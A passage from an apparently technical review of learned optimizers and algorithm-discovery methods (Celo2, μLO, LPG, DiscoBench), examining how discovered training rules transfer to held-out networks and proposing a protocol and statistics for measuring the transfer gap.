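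On a language model with 355 million parameters, μLO finished with a loss of 3.18, compared with 2.91 for Adam and 2.89 for the published VeLO. Thérien and colleagues report that μLO beats VeLO on the kind of task used in μLO's search, but that VeLO does better on other tasks. Correct scaling evidently doesn't provide all the benefits VeLO gained from its far larger search.

### Celo2 normalises every update

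*VeLO*'s optimizer learned both how to change each weight and how to adjust the step size during training. *Celo* (2025) simplified this design and cut the search to 24 GPU-hours, but its optimizer still learned a step-size schedule. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) attribute Celo's failure on large networks to this learned schedule, and their new optimizer has the user set the step size instead.

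Celo2 applies a tiny network, with two hidden layers of eight units, to every weight. The inputs include the weight, its gradient and several running averages. The network returns a single number, and the numbers for a whole weight matrix form a proposed update $u$. Celo2 then changes the matrix $p$ by

$$p \leftarrow p - \eta\,\frac{u}{\mathrm{rms}(u)} - \eta\alpha p,$$

where rms($u$) is the root mean square of the entries of $u$, η is the learning rate and α controls weight decay. Multiplying $u$ by 10 also multiplies rms($u$) by 10, so the step stays the same. A search with this formula cannot compensate for a bad learning rate by making every update larger.

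Celo2 also orthogonalises $u$ before normalising. A matrix usually stretches inputs more in some directions than in others, and orthogonalising it makes the stretch nearly equal in all directions. This step comes from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer that orthogonalises a running average of the gradients. Celo2 uses AdamW for embeddings and other parameters outside the main weight matrices.

Orthogonalising reduces the problem with wide layers but doesn't remove it. An orthogonal $n$ by $n$ matrix has entries with a root mean square of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so normalising multiplies it by $\sqrt{n}$. An input vector of $n$ signals, each +1 or −1, also has length $\sqrt{n}$. The update therefore changes the layer's output by a vector of length $\eta n$, or about $\eta\sqrt{n}$ per unit. With $\eta = 0.001$, the change per unit is 0.011 at width 128 and 0.091 at width 8,192. Normalising without orthogonalising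 would allow changes of up to 0.128 and 8.192.

The user has to make up the rest by tuning the learning rate η. The best learning rate for Celo2 was 0.000464 on a language model of width 384 and 0.00002 on one of width 2,048, a 23-fold drop. The larger model was also deeper and trained for longer, so width may not account for the whole drop. AdamW's best learning rate fell more, by a factor of about 99.

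Moudgil and colleagues searched for an optimizer using small dense networks that classified images of eight by eight pixels. The search took 4.5 GPU-hours, compared with about 4,000 TPU-months for VeLO. The resulting optimizer trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the networks in the search, and reached a lower loss than AdamW and VeLO. It also beat both on a vision Transformer trained for 50,000 steps, reaching VeLO's final loss in about half as many steps. On three Atari-style games with PPO, it matched AdamW, while agents trained with VeLO stopped improving early.

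AdamW is a strong baseline here because Moudgil and colleagues started from settings that earlier work had found with larger tuning budgets. VeLO was at a disadvantage because it ran untuned, as intended, while Celo2 used the best of seven learning rates and, on the language models, three weight decay strengths. Someone with time for only one run would not get Celo2's reported results.

### How much of Celo2's success comes from learning?

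A comparison of Celo2 and Muon on a 124-million-parameter language model comes closest to answering this question. Moudgil and colleagues set up the two optimizers to differ only in what they orthogonalised. Muon used a running average of the gradients, and Celo2 used the output of its learned network. The final losses were 3.3564 for Muon and 3.3559 for Celo2. Celo2 had the lower loss for most of the run, but a final difference of 0.0005 could easily come from random variation. Most of the final performance in this test must therefore come from the parts the optimizers share, all of which are hand-designed.

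The learned network is still a capable update rule without orthogonalisation or AdamW. This simpler version of Celo2 trained the same language model stably, though with a higher loss. The ablations also show that normalising updates during the search helps. On a language model with 30 million parameters, the simpler version reached a loss of 3.812 with normalisation both during and after the search, 3.961 without any normalisation, and 3.992 with normalisation only after the search. The search apparently finds a better rule when the rule doesn't also have to control the overall step size.

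Moudgil and colleagues ran all these ablations on a language model and used the results to choose Celo2's design. For example, a learned network with four units per layer gave a loss of 4.128 instead of 3.812. The search used no text and no Transformers, but the design is partly fitted to language models, so they are not a completely held-out test. This concern applies less to the results on vision Transformers and games.

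### Learning a schedule and keeping a hand-designed optimizer

*A Generalizable Approach to Learning Optimizers* (Almeida, Winter and colleagues, 2021) uses a hand-designed optimizer similar to Adam to compute every weight change. A learned controller adjusts that optimizer's settings, such as the learning rate and weight decay, between 2 and 128 times during a run. The controller is a 256-unit LSTM trained with PPO to achieve a good final validation loss.

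Celo's learned schedule failed on large networks, but that doesn't rule out learned controllers. Almeida and colleagues removed most of the information that would let theirs memorise settings for particular networks. Its inputs are unitless and include the ratio of training to validation loss, the angle between the gradient and its running average, and the fraction of training completed. The controller can only scale the current learning rate, not set it to a specific value such as 0.001, and every run in the search starts from random settings. A useful controller therefore has to respond to how training is going, for instance by lowering the learning rate when progress stalls.

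The controller raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 71.4% with tuned AdamW to 73.5%, even though the search included no residual networks. Tuned SGD did better, at 74.7%. On a language model with 760 million parameters, the controller lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 45.6 with tuned AdamW to 32.5. Part of this gain came from the underlying optimizer, which had more features than AdamW. With a more standard optimizer and only four adjustable settings, perplexity was 37.7, which is about 60% of the original improvement.

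Almeida and colleagues then recorded the schedule from that last run and reused it, without the controller, on larger language models. These models reached a given loss about 2.5 times as fast as with the original schedule. The largest took 300 GPU-days to train, while training runs in the search had averaged 170 GPU-seconds.

The controller's one reported failure was on a shallow network. Almeida and colleagues trained two recommendation models on the same film ratings and measured the hit ratio, the share of cases in which a suitable film appears among the recommendations. The controller raised the ratio from 65.8% to 67.1% on the deeper model but lowered it from 64.0% to 55.5% on the other, which has no hidden nonlinear layers. Since the data were the same, the architecture is the likely cause, and Almeida and colleagues suspect that the controller had specialised in deep networks. A rule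 can depend on the kind of network used in its search even if it never reads weights or gradients directly.

### Using more varied learners in the search

A search can also penalise rules that depend on one kind of network by training several kinds. Thérien and colleagues tested this by running the search for μLO with a single width of 128 and again with all three widths. The three-width version did better on wide networks and in runs of 5,000 steps. The improvement may have come from the variety of widths or from the larger networks, which went up to width 1,024. A network of width 8,192 is 64 times as wide as those in the single-width search, but only 8 times as wide as the largest in the three-width search. A search that used only width 1,024 would help to separate the two explanations.

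Using several widths in the search was not enough without μP. The control that diverged beyond width 2,048 also came from a search that used all three widths (128, 512 and 1,024). An optimizer can learn steps that are acceptable at those widths without learning how the right step size changes with width, which μP specifies directly.

Almeida and colleagues compared their full search, which covered dense, convolutional and recurrent networks and Transformers, with two narrower searches. One used only dense and convolutional networks on three datasets of small grey images similar to MNIST. The other used only noisy quadratic functions and no neural networks. The table gives the percentage of test tasks on which each controller was at least twice as fast as AdamW baselines.

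| Test tasks | Full search | Small images only | Quadratic functions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69 | 63 | 29 |
| Dense networks, small images | 44 | 48 | 7 |
| Convolutional networks, small images | 78 | 83 | 10 |
| Recurrent networks, text | 83 | 72 | 48 |
| Transformers, text | 71 | 54 | 31 |

The full search did much better on Transformers and somewhat worse on the tasks that the narrower search had specialised in. But the controller from the small-image search still transferred well. On the language model with 760 million parameters, it reached a perplexity of 40.9, better than AdamW's 45.6, although its search had included neither text nor attention layers. Although limited to small images, that search could draw on more than 50 billion combinations of task settings. These comparisons changed the data along with the networks, so they don't measure the value of architectural variety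 alone.

Including a real variety of inner learners in the search takes a lot of compute. A hidden layer with 1,024 units has 64 times as many weights as one with 128, and a search that samples μLO's three widths equally does about 27 times as much hidden-layer arithmetic per step as one that uses only the narrowest. Almeida and colleagues used just under 512 GPU-days for their full search.

Celo2 uses a substitute that needs less compute, called task augmentation. For each training run in the search, it multiplies the network's weights by a random factor, which also changes the gradients. Huang and colleagues used factors between 0.001 and 1,000 in their searches. The network keeps its architecture and dataset, but the optimizer receives weights and gradients on very different scales. In Celo2's ablation, augmentation lowered the loss on the language model from 4.417 to 3.812, about four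 times the improvement from normalisation. Moudgil and colleagues found that optimizers from a search with augmentation could also use higher learning rates.

There is much less evidence of this kind for reinforcement-learning rules, since even LPG's search never varied the agent on its own.

### Starting from a known algorithm

A search that begins with a random rule has to rediscover basic facts about training from a few small networks. Huang and colleagues avoid this by having the learned optimizer first imitate a hand-designed one. At every step of a training run in the search, both optimizers propose new weights, and the run continues from a mixture:

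$$\theta_{\text{next}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{hand-designed}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{learned}}.$$

At first α is 0, and the search scores updates only by how closely they match the direction and length of the hand-designed ones. As α rises to 1, the score depends increasingly on the network's loss, so the learned optimizer can improve on the hand-designed updates. Matching the direction mattered more than matching the length, and the best weights were 0.7 for direction and 0.3 for length.

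The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent for two designs, each with an ordinary search and with this one, which also includes more late-stage training. All the searches used the same tiny dense network.

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8 | 74.0 |
| Small design by Metz and colleagues, ordinary search | 65.3 | 32.1 |
| Same design, imitation and late-stage training | 74.1 | 75.2 |
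| Celo2, ordinary search | 75.8 | 75.9 |
| Celo2, imitation and late-stage training | 76.1 | 76.4 |

On the vision Transformer, changing either the design or the search raised accuracy from 32% to more than 75%, but making both changes added only about one more percentage point. The two changes probably fix much the same problem. The small design's result also shows that Celo2's normalisation isn't the only way to train a large Transformer after a search on tiny networks.

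Imitation works best when the learned design can reproduce the teacher's updates. AdamW was the best teacher for the small design, which handles each weight separately, and Muon was the best for Celo2. With Muon as its teacher, Celo2 beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, though the team had chosen one setting of the search by its results on the 124-million-parameter model. Muon was best on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues conclude that their optimizers still generalise less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones.

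A language model can start from a known algorithm more directly, by editing its code. Goldie and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with learned neural rules. They gave OpenAI's o3-mini a standard algorithm such as PPO, SGD or Adam, asked for improvements, and reported each proposal's results back to it. The searches used either Ant (a simulated four-legged robot) or the MinAtar games, and they tested the best proposals in other environments. They didn't vary the agent's architecture separately, so this isn't a controlled test of transfer between networks.

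For the penalty term in Learned Policy Optimisation, the language model's proposals did worse than the neural rule in the environments used in the search but better in new ones. These proposals were close to PPO, which already works in many environments. For a recurrent version of OPEN, the best proposal was very similar to Adam and again did better than the neural rule in new environments. The language model found it early, and later attempts to use more of OPEN's inputs made performance much worse. For a simple learned optimizer that reads only weights, gradients and running averages, the proposals did best in both the search environments and new ones.

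Part of this success comes from tuning. Goldie and colleagues tuned the starting algorithm's settings separately for every environment, including the new ones, and the proposals used those settings. A proposal close to Adam should transfer about as well as Adam if it receives a suitable learning rate each time. The approach also needs a good starting point and inputs that the language model can use. It failed badly on a version of OPEN without recurrence, and they couldn't try it on LPG because they had no established algorithm with the same interface to start from.

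### Distilling a rule into another network

Distillation trains a new rule, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. Goldie and colleagues generated artificial inputs, passed them through the original rule, and trained the student to minimise the squared difference between its outputs and the original's. They hoped the student would copy the main pattern and lose some details specific to the original's search. Training the student requires no further interaction with environments, although they used the original environments to choose the best version.

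| Original rule | Student of the same size | Symbolic formula |
|---|---|---|
| Learned Policy Optimisation | Small gains in new environments | Similar to the other students |
| OPEN without recurrence | Small gain after the Min-Atar search | Failed |
| Recurrent OPEN | Worse than the original | Not tried |
| LPG | Higher average on Min-Atar, but uncertain | Not tried |

Students with layers half as wide sometimes performed worse, probably because they were too small to reproduce the rule. LPG was an exception, with students of both sizes scoring higher on average than the original. LPG's network has about 200,000 parameters, compared with about 1,000 for OPEN, so distillation may have removed more unnecessary detail from it. Goldie and colleagues ran only one search for each rule, so the small gains might not appear in a repeat.

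Recurrent OPEN was harder to copy because it carries its memory through a whole training run, which can last tens of thousands of steps. The students learned from sequences of only 20 or 100 steps, so they could match the original closely over those steps and still drift away later.

For symbolic distillation, a program searched for a formula that reproduces the neural rule. This worked with Learned Policy Optimisation, which has seven inputs. With OPEN's larger set of inputs, the search tended to settle on nearly constant formulas, one of which produced invalid numbers in new environments. A recurrent rule would be harder still. LPG has 19 inputs per step, so a formula covering 20 steps would need 380 variables. Goldie and colleagues found little support for some researchers' expectation that formulas transfer better than neural networks because they are simpler. They recommend asking a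 language model for a new rule instead, wherever a good starting algorithm exists.

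## How should a test on held-out learners be designed?

Few of the results so far isolate the effect of a new network. A better test needs a measure that separates the rule's weakness from the difficulty of the new network. Researchers also need to make some decisions before they know any results.

### The transfer gap as a difference of differences

Suppose a discovered rule trains the network used in the search to a score of 80, while a tuned baseline such as Adam reaches 70 on the same network. On a held-out network, with the same task and data, the rule scores 60 and the baseline 65.

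| | Search's network | Held-out network | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered rule | 80 | 60 | −20 |
| Tuned baseline | 70 | 65 | −5 |
| Rule's lead | 10 | −5 | −15 |

With $R$ for the rule's score and $B$ for the baseline's, the transfer gap is

$$T = (R_{\text{old}} - B_{\text{old}}) - (R_{\text{new}} - B_{\text{new}}) = (80-70)-(60-65) = 15.$$

The rule's score fell by 20 points and the baseline's fell by 5, which suggests that about 5 points of the rule's drop occurred because the new network is harder to train. The other 15 points are specific to the rule, assuming that a rule with no special dependence on the old network would have fallen as far as the baseline did. That assumption can fail, for example when scores on the new network are so close to the maximum that no rule could have a large lead.

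$T$ measures how much of the lead disappears, not whether the rule is still worth using. If a rule's lead shrinks from 30 points to 15, the gap is also 15, but the rule still beats the baseline on the new network. Researchers should therefore report all four scores with the gap.

### A protocol in six steps

1. Fix the held-out learners before the search starts. List their architectures, sizes, optimizers and training lengths, with some inside the range that the search samples and some outside it. Choose the baselines and the score at the same time. Drawing the learners at random from a longer list makes it harder to pick convenient ones. AlgoPerf, the benchmark for training algorithms in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), includes random variants of its standard problems for this purpose. In a competition that *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) analyses,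 the organisers sampled one variant per dataset. For MRI scans they drew a network with tanh units, which is close to a one-factor swap.

2. Change one factor at a time, then several together. With five properties, testing every combination of old and new takes 32 set-ups, but the original, five one-factor swaps and one joint swap take only seven. The joint swap can reveal problems that the single swaps miss. If the gap is 15 points for a new network, 4 for a new game and 27 for both, the combination accounts for 8 points.

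3. Give the rule and the baseline equal tuning budgets on every learner. If Adam gets seven learning rates on the new network, the rule should get seven step sizes. For a rule that users are meant to run untuned, report the baseline both with its old settings and after retuning.

4. Choose the final rule without using the held-out learners. A search produces many candidates, and the score for choosing among them can come from a separate group of validation learners. Any learner that influences a choice belongs in that group. By this standard, the two Atari games that helped Oh and colleagues select the final version of LPG were validation games.

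5. Repeat the search with several random seeds. Metz and colleagues found large differences between searches that varied only in their seed, so a single search may produce an unusually good or bad rule.

6. Report every failure to train. Decide in advance what counts as a failure, such as a crash, invalid numbers, or a final score no better than an untrained network's.

A test can also account for tuning through its time limits. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) gives AlgoPerf results for nine standard problems, each with a time limit. Methods that must tune themselves get 1.5 times the usual limit, which for a vision Transformer means about 27 hours instead of 18. A similar allowance would suit a comparison between an untuned discovered rule and a baseline that needs several trial runs.

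### How certain is the gap?

The gap combines four averages, so it is less certain than any one of them. If each average has a standard error of $s$ and the errors are independent, the standard error of $T$ is

$$\sqrt{s^2+s^2+s^2+s^2} = 2s.$$

Suppose repeated training runs have a standard deviation of 8 points. With 16 runs for each average, $s$ is 2, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap of 15 is about 7 to 23. With four runs for each average, $s$ is 4 and the interval is about −1 to 31, so the test couldn't show that a gap exists.

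These intervals cover only the variation between training runs with one frozen rule. Another search might have found a different rule. If $K$ searches each produce one rule and $M$ runs test each of them, the variance of the rules' average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{search}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{KM}.$$

Adding test runs shrinks only the second term. Suppose five searches produce rules with gaps of 2, 9, 15, 21 and 28 points. The average is again 15, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 28. A researcher with compute for only one search could have reported a gap of 2 or 28, with a narrow interval around either. Goldie and colleagues ran a single search for each rule in their 2025 comparison, so their intervals leave out the variation between searches. The same reasoning applies to the held-out networks, because many runs on one wide network don't show how the gap varies across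 networks.

For each environment, they trained 16 agents and computed 95% intervals by bootstrapping (resampling the runs many times and recalculating the result). They summarised the scores with the interquartile mean, which discards the four lowest and four highest of the 16 runs and averages the rest. This keeps a few extreme runs from dominating, but it can hide failures. If a rule scores 80 in twelve runs and 0 in the other four, the interquartile mean is 80, while the ordinary mean is 60.

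An average of published results can leave out failures. When a formula from symbolic distillation produced invalid numbers in new environments, one paper omitted it from the plot and mentioned this in the caption. Someone who later averaged the plotted results would include only the rules that worked.

Measures of speed can also hide failures. Rezk and colleagues used the median over several runs for each optimizer's time to a target loss, and a rule can fail in two runs out of five without much effect on the median. VeLO missed the training targets for MRI scans and ImageNet with both of the planned run lengths they tried. They list these cases as timeouts. An average over the remaining times would have described only the problems on which VeLO succeeded.

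### The baseline and the scale can change the gap

In the example, the baseline fell from 70 to 65. Suppose another baseline falls from 68 to 50 on the same two networks. Measured against it, the gap is

$$(80-68)-(60-50) = 2.$$

The rule's scores haven't changed, but now almost all of its drop seems to be due to the new network. The first baseline is the better comparison here because it shows that the new network can be trained to 65. In general, researchers should fix a list of baselines in advance, compare the rule with the strongest one on each network, and report the others too.

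Picking the strongest baseline by its test score slightly inflates that score. If five baselines are equally good and each mean score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest of the five will be about 2.3 points too high on average. Using one set of runs to choose the baseline and another to score it avoids this bias.

A weak implementation can distort the comparison more. In *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents try to improve one part of a machine-learning method. Every baseline must first reproduce its published performance in the benchmark's code, and when the researchers shrink a problem to save compute, the baselines must also keep their published ranking. The benchmark rejects methods that exceed a limit on trainable parameters, since a larger network could raise the score by itself. Network size also matters when testing rules like DiscoRL, whose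 agents need hundreds of extra outputs and can end up larger than the baseline's.

The result can also depend on whether scores are compared by difference or by ratio. Suppose the rule's score falls from 80 on the training learners to 40 on the held-out ones, while the baseline's falls from 60 to 24. The rule's lead shrinks by 4 points, from 20 to 16, but the ratio of its score to the baseline's rises from 1.33 to 1.67. Neither comparison is always right, so experimenters should choose one before they see the results.

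Normalised scores make different problems comparable, but they need a suitable reference. In the 2025 comparison, Goldie and colleagues divided all returns in an environment by the average return of the original neural rule. This works for comparing ways of finding a rule, but it would work badly for tracking one rule across networks, because the original rule would score 1 on every network, even those where it barely learned.

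Lyu and colleagues use the baselines as the reference. The worst baseline in each setting scores 0 and the best scores 0.5. For a measure with no upper limit, a result $x$ gets

$$2\sigma\!\left(\frac{x-x_{\text{worst}}}{\lambda}\right)-1, \qquad \lambda = \frac{x_{\text{best}}-x_{\text{worst}}}{\ln 3},$$

where σ is the sigmoid function. A score above 0.5 thus means that the method beat every baseline on that network, however hard the network is to train. But the spread between the baselines affects the size of the score. If they range from 45 to 65, a method that reaches 66 gets 0.52. If they range from 64 to 65, the same result gets 0.80.

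One way to combine the scores from $K$ networks is to take their geometric mean, which is the $K$-th root of their product. Scores of 0.7 and 0.1 then give 0.26, compared with an ordinary average of 0.40, and a zero on any network makes the total zero. This is sensible if users need a rule that works on all of the networks, but the combined score doesn't show which network lowered it.

AlgoPerf sets a separate target for each problem, so a method isn't penalised just because a variant of a network reaches slightly lower quality than the standard version. The target for the MRI network with tanh units was an image similarity of 0.718, where 1 is a perfect match. The 2026 results list a target of 0.724 for the standard network.

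### Telling a Goodhart effect from other causes

A gap of 15 points could have several causes. The step size may be wrong for the new network. The rule may be receiving inputs unlike those in the search, which is ordinary distribution shift. Or the search may have raised its score by exploiting a quirk of its set-up, which is a meta-level Goodhart effect.

Retuning the learning rate is usually the easiest check. Suppose a rule beat the baseline by 10 points on the old network, where both were well tuned, but trails it by 5 on the held-out network, 60 to 65. A learning rate three times smaller raises the rule's score to 72, while a similar sweep raises the baseline's to 66. The rule now leads by 6, so it has lost 4 points of its advantage instead of 15, and the wrong step size accounted for the other 11. The sweep has to scale the final weight changes, because Adam would mostly cancel a constant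 multiplying a learned loss. In Luo and Li's tests of Disco103, this check gave evidence against a poor learning rate as the explanation.

The old network needs the same check. The baseline may have scored only 70 there because the search held its learning rate at a poor value, and tuning might raise the score to 79. In that case, nine points of the rule's ten-point lead came from correcting the learning rate, and that gain is the Goodhart effect.

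The next check is to plot the inner loss, which the network minimises, alongside the outer objective, such as accuracy or return. If a learned loss falls steadily on the new network while accuracy stays flat, the optimizer is working but minimising the loss no longer improves predictions. If the loss swings up and down or grows, the steps are probably too large. If it barely moves, they may be too small, or the gradients may not be reaching the weights. The same plot for the old network shows which of these patterns are new.

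Reinforcement learning makes these curves harder to interpret. An improving agent reaches new situations, so its loss can rise while its return improves. With a rule like LPG, the targets also change throughout training. Computing the loss on a fixed set of recorded play can help, although the agent may no longer encounter those situations later in training.

Neither curve can show an error in the outer objective itself. To find one, researchers can retest the rule on the network used in the search but measure the result differently, for example with independently written scoring code, new random seeds or full-length training runs. If the rule's advantage disappears, a change of network can't be the cause, so the search must have selected for luck, short runs or a fault in the scoring.

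Comparing rules from different stages of the search helps show when their performance changed. In this hypothetical search, the researchers saved three versions of a rule and later tested each on both networks.

| Version | Lead on the search's network | Lead on the held-out network |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 3 |
| Middle | 8 | 6 |
| Late | 10 | −5 |

The late part of the search gained 2 points on the original network and lost 11 on the held-out one. Ordinary distribution shift would more likely have produced a weak held-out result from the beginning, but the middle version worked on both networks. If researchers choose the middle version because of this table, they need new held-out learners for the final test.

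Metz and colleagues observed overfitting with a turning point like this, though in a joint swap. Lyu and colleagues found something similar when they had two automated systems improve a method but showed them only two of its three test settings. One system evolved a population of programs, and the other also updated the language model that wrote them. Scores on the hidden setting fell even as scores on the visible ones held steady or rose.

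More search doesn't always have this effect. In other experiments by Lyu and colleagues, agents could normally run only three tests before submitting a method. For most models, the difference between the ordinary settings and a deliberately unusual one shrank from the first proposal to the last. Perhaps three tests were too few for the agents to fit the details of particular settings.

A turning point still doesn't show whether a rule has specialised in one network or exploits a bug. Changing the network or the evaluation gradually can help. If performance declines steadily as width grows from 32 to 512 units, the rule has plausibly specialised. If performance collapses after a change that should hardly matter, such as evaluating the agent at a slightly different moment, the scoring should be checked for a bug.

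### DiscoGen and DiscoBench hide the test until the search ends

Goldie and colleagues (2026) built DiscoGen to generate problems for agents that discover algorithms. It covers 14 areas of machine learning, including image classification, language modelling and reinforcement learning. Each problem specifies which parts of a training program the agent may rewrite, such as the loss or the optimizer, and which datasets or games it may experiment with. DiscoGen can produce about 99 billion problems from different combinations of these choices, though 98% of them are in multi-agent reinforcement learning.

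DiscoGen creates the test files only after the agent finishes its search. It then keeps the parts the agent was allowed to rewrite and replaces everything else with fresh copies, which discards any changes to the scoring code. This enforces the first and fourth steps of the protocol for datasets, because the agent has no test results to select on.

DiscoBench is a fixed set of these problems for comparing agents. Goldie and colleagues tested three language models on it, with three searches per problem, and compared the algorithms the models produced with the unmodified program. They report Elo ratings, where a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about 91% of comparisons. The table gives the unmodified program's rating, with 95% intervals.

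| Problems | Search datasets | Hidden datasets |
|---|---|---|
| All of DiscoBench | 1129 (1109–1150) | 1144 (1120–1166) |
| One part to rewrite, three valid attempts from every model | 1080 (1050–1112) | 1153 (1122–1187) |
| All parts to rewrite at once | 1443 (1340–1621) | 1388 (1264–1575) |

The middle row is the best evidence of meta-overfitting, because it excludes failed attempts and its intervals don't overlap. Against the strongest model, DeepSeek-v3.2, the unmodified program's expected share of wins rose from 54% on the search datasets to 71% on the hidden ones. The model's deficit grew from 31 points to 155, so its transfer gap under the formula above was 124. The other two models had gaps of 105 and 64.

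The other rows are less clear. The rise over all of DiscoBench is small compared with its uncertainty, and when the models had to rewrite every part, the unmodified program's rating fell. Those ratings are very uncertain because few attempts produced working code. Elo ratings also don't reflect how large each win was. Goldie and colleagues reserved slow datasets for the test, so the hidden datasets differ systematically from the others.

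Choosing by the score on the search datasets could also have been a mistake. In another experiment, a second language model improved the agent's instructions using 1, 5, 10 or 30 generated problems. On new problems from the same areas, the instructions improved with five problems had the highest rating on the search datasets, at 1063, but only 978 on the hidden datasets. The instructions improved with 30 problems were rated 1047 on the search datasets and 1067 on the hidden ones.

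Between 52% and 66% of attempts were valid, depending on the model. Most failures came from syntax errors or from code that fitted the search datasets too closely, for instance by hard-coding the shape of the data. A loss written for ten classes crashes on a dataset with 100, and a hard-coded layer width would cause the same problem on a new network. Errors like these are often easy to fix, so a report should separate them from cases in which the code runs but the network doesn't learn.

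### Few of these problems hold out a network

DiscoGen mainly tests whether an algorithm works on new data. In some areas it also offers a choice of network type, which Goldie and colleagues call the backend. A reinforcement learning agent can be feed-forward, recurrent or a Transformer, and a language model can be a Transformer or a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention. But each problem uses the same backend for the search and the test, so no problem involves finding a loss with a feed-forward network and then testing it with a recurrent one.

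Model unlearning does allow new networks. In this area, the agent writes a loss for fine-tuning a language model so that it forgets certain information but keeps its other abilities. DiscoGen can pair each dataset with any of 13 models, from families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, so the test can include a model that was absent from the search. However, the search and the test can't share a dataset, so a new model always comes with new data. DiscoBench uses the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for all of its unlearning problems, so it doesn't test on new models.

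The results show why a joint swap like this is hard to interpret. Goldie and colleagues compared the rankings of the three models and the unmodified program across problems. Some groups of problems produced similar rankings on the search datasets, but most of this pattern disappeared on the hidden datasets, even though only the data had changed.

To test held-out learners, researchers could search for an unlearning loss with one model, then freeze it and apply it to another model with the same dataset. For comparison, they could tune a standard loss equally on both models. Before using the reinforcement-learning backends, they would have to check that the code can handle a recurrent agent's memory.

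### Faults that every learner shares

A rule can pass all of these tests and still have a fault that doesn't depend on the learner. If it beats the baseline 80 to 70 on the old network and 75 to 65 on the new one, the transfer gap is zero, even if the whole lead comes from an error in the game's simulator. DiscoGen's fresh copies remove any changes an agent made to the scoring code, but they also restore any errors that were there from the start.

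The learners in a test can also share less obvious properties, such as using batch normalisation, starting from random weights or training for the same number of steps. If the rule relies on one of these, changing only width, depth and activation function won't reveal it. Listing what all the learners have in common is an easy way to find other properties to vary.

The number of learners also limits the conclusion. If researchers draw ten held-out networks at random from a large collection and the rule works on all ten, it could still fail on a quarter of the collection. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is

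$$1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26.$$

Lowering this limit to 5% would take 59 networks with no failures, and the limit would still apply only to the collection those networks came from.
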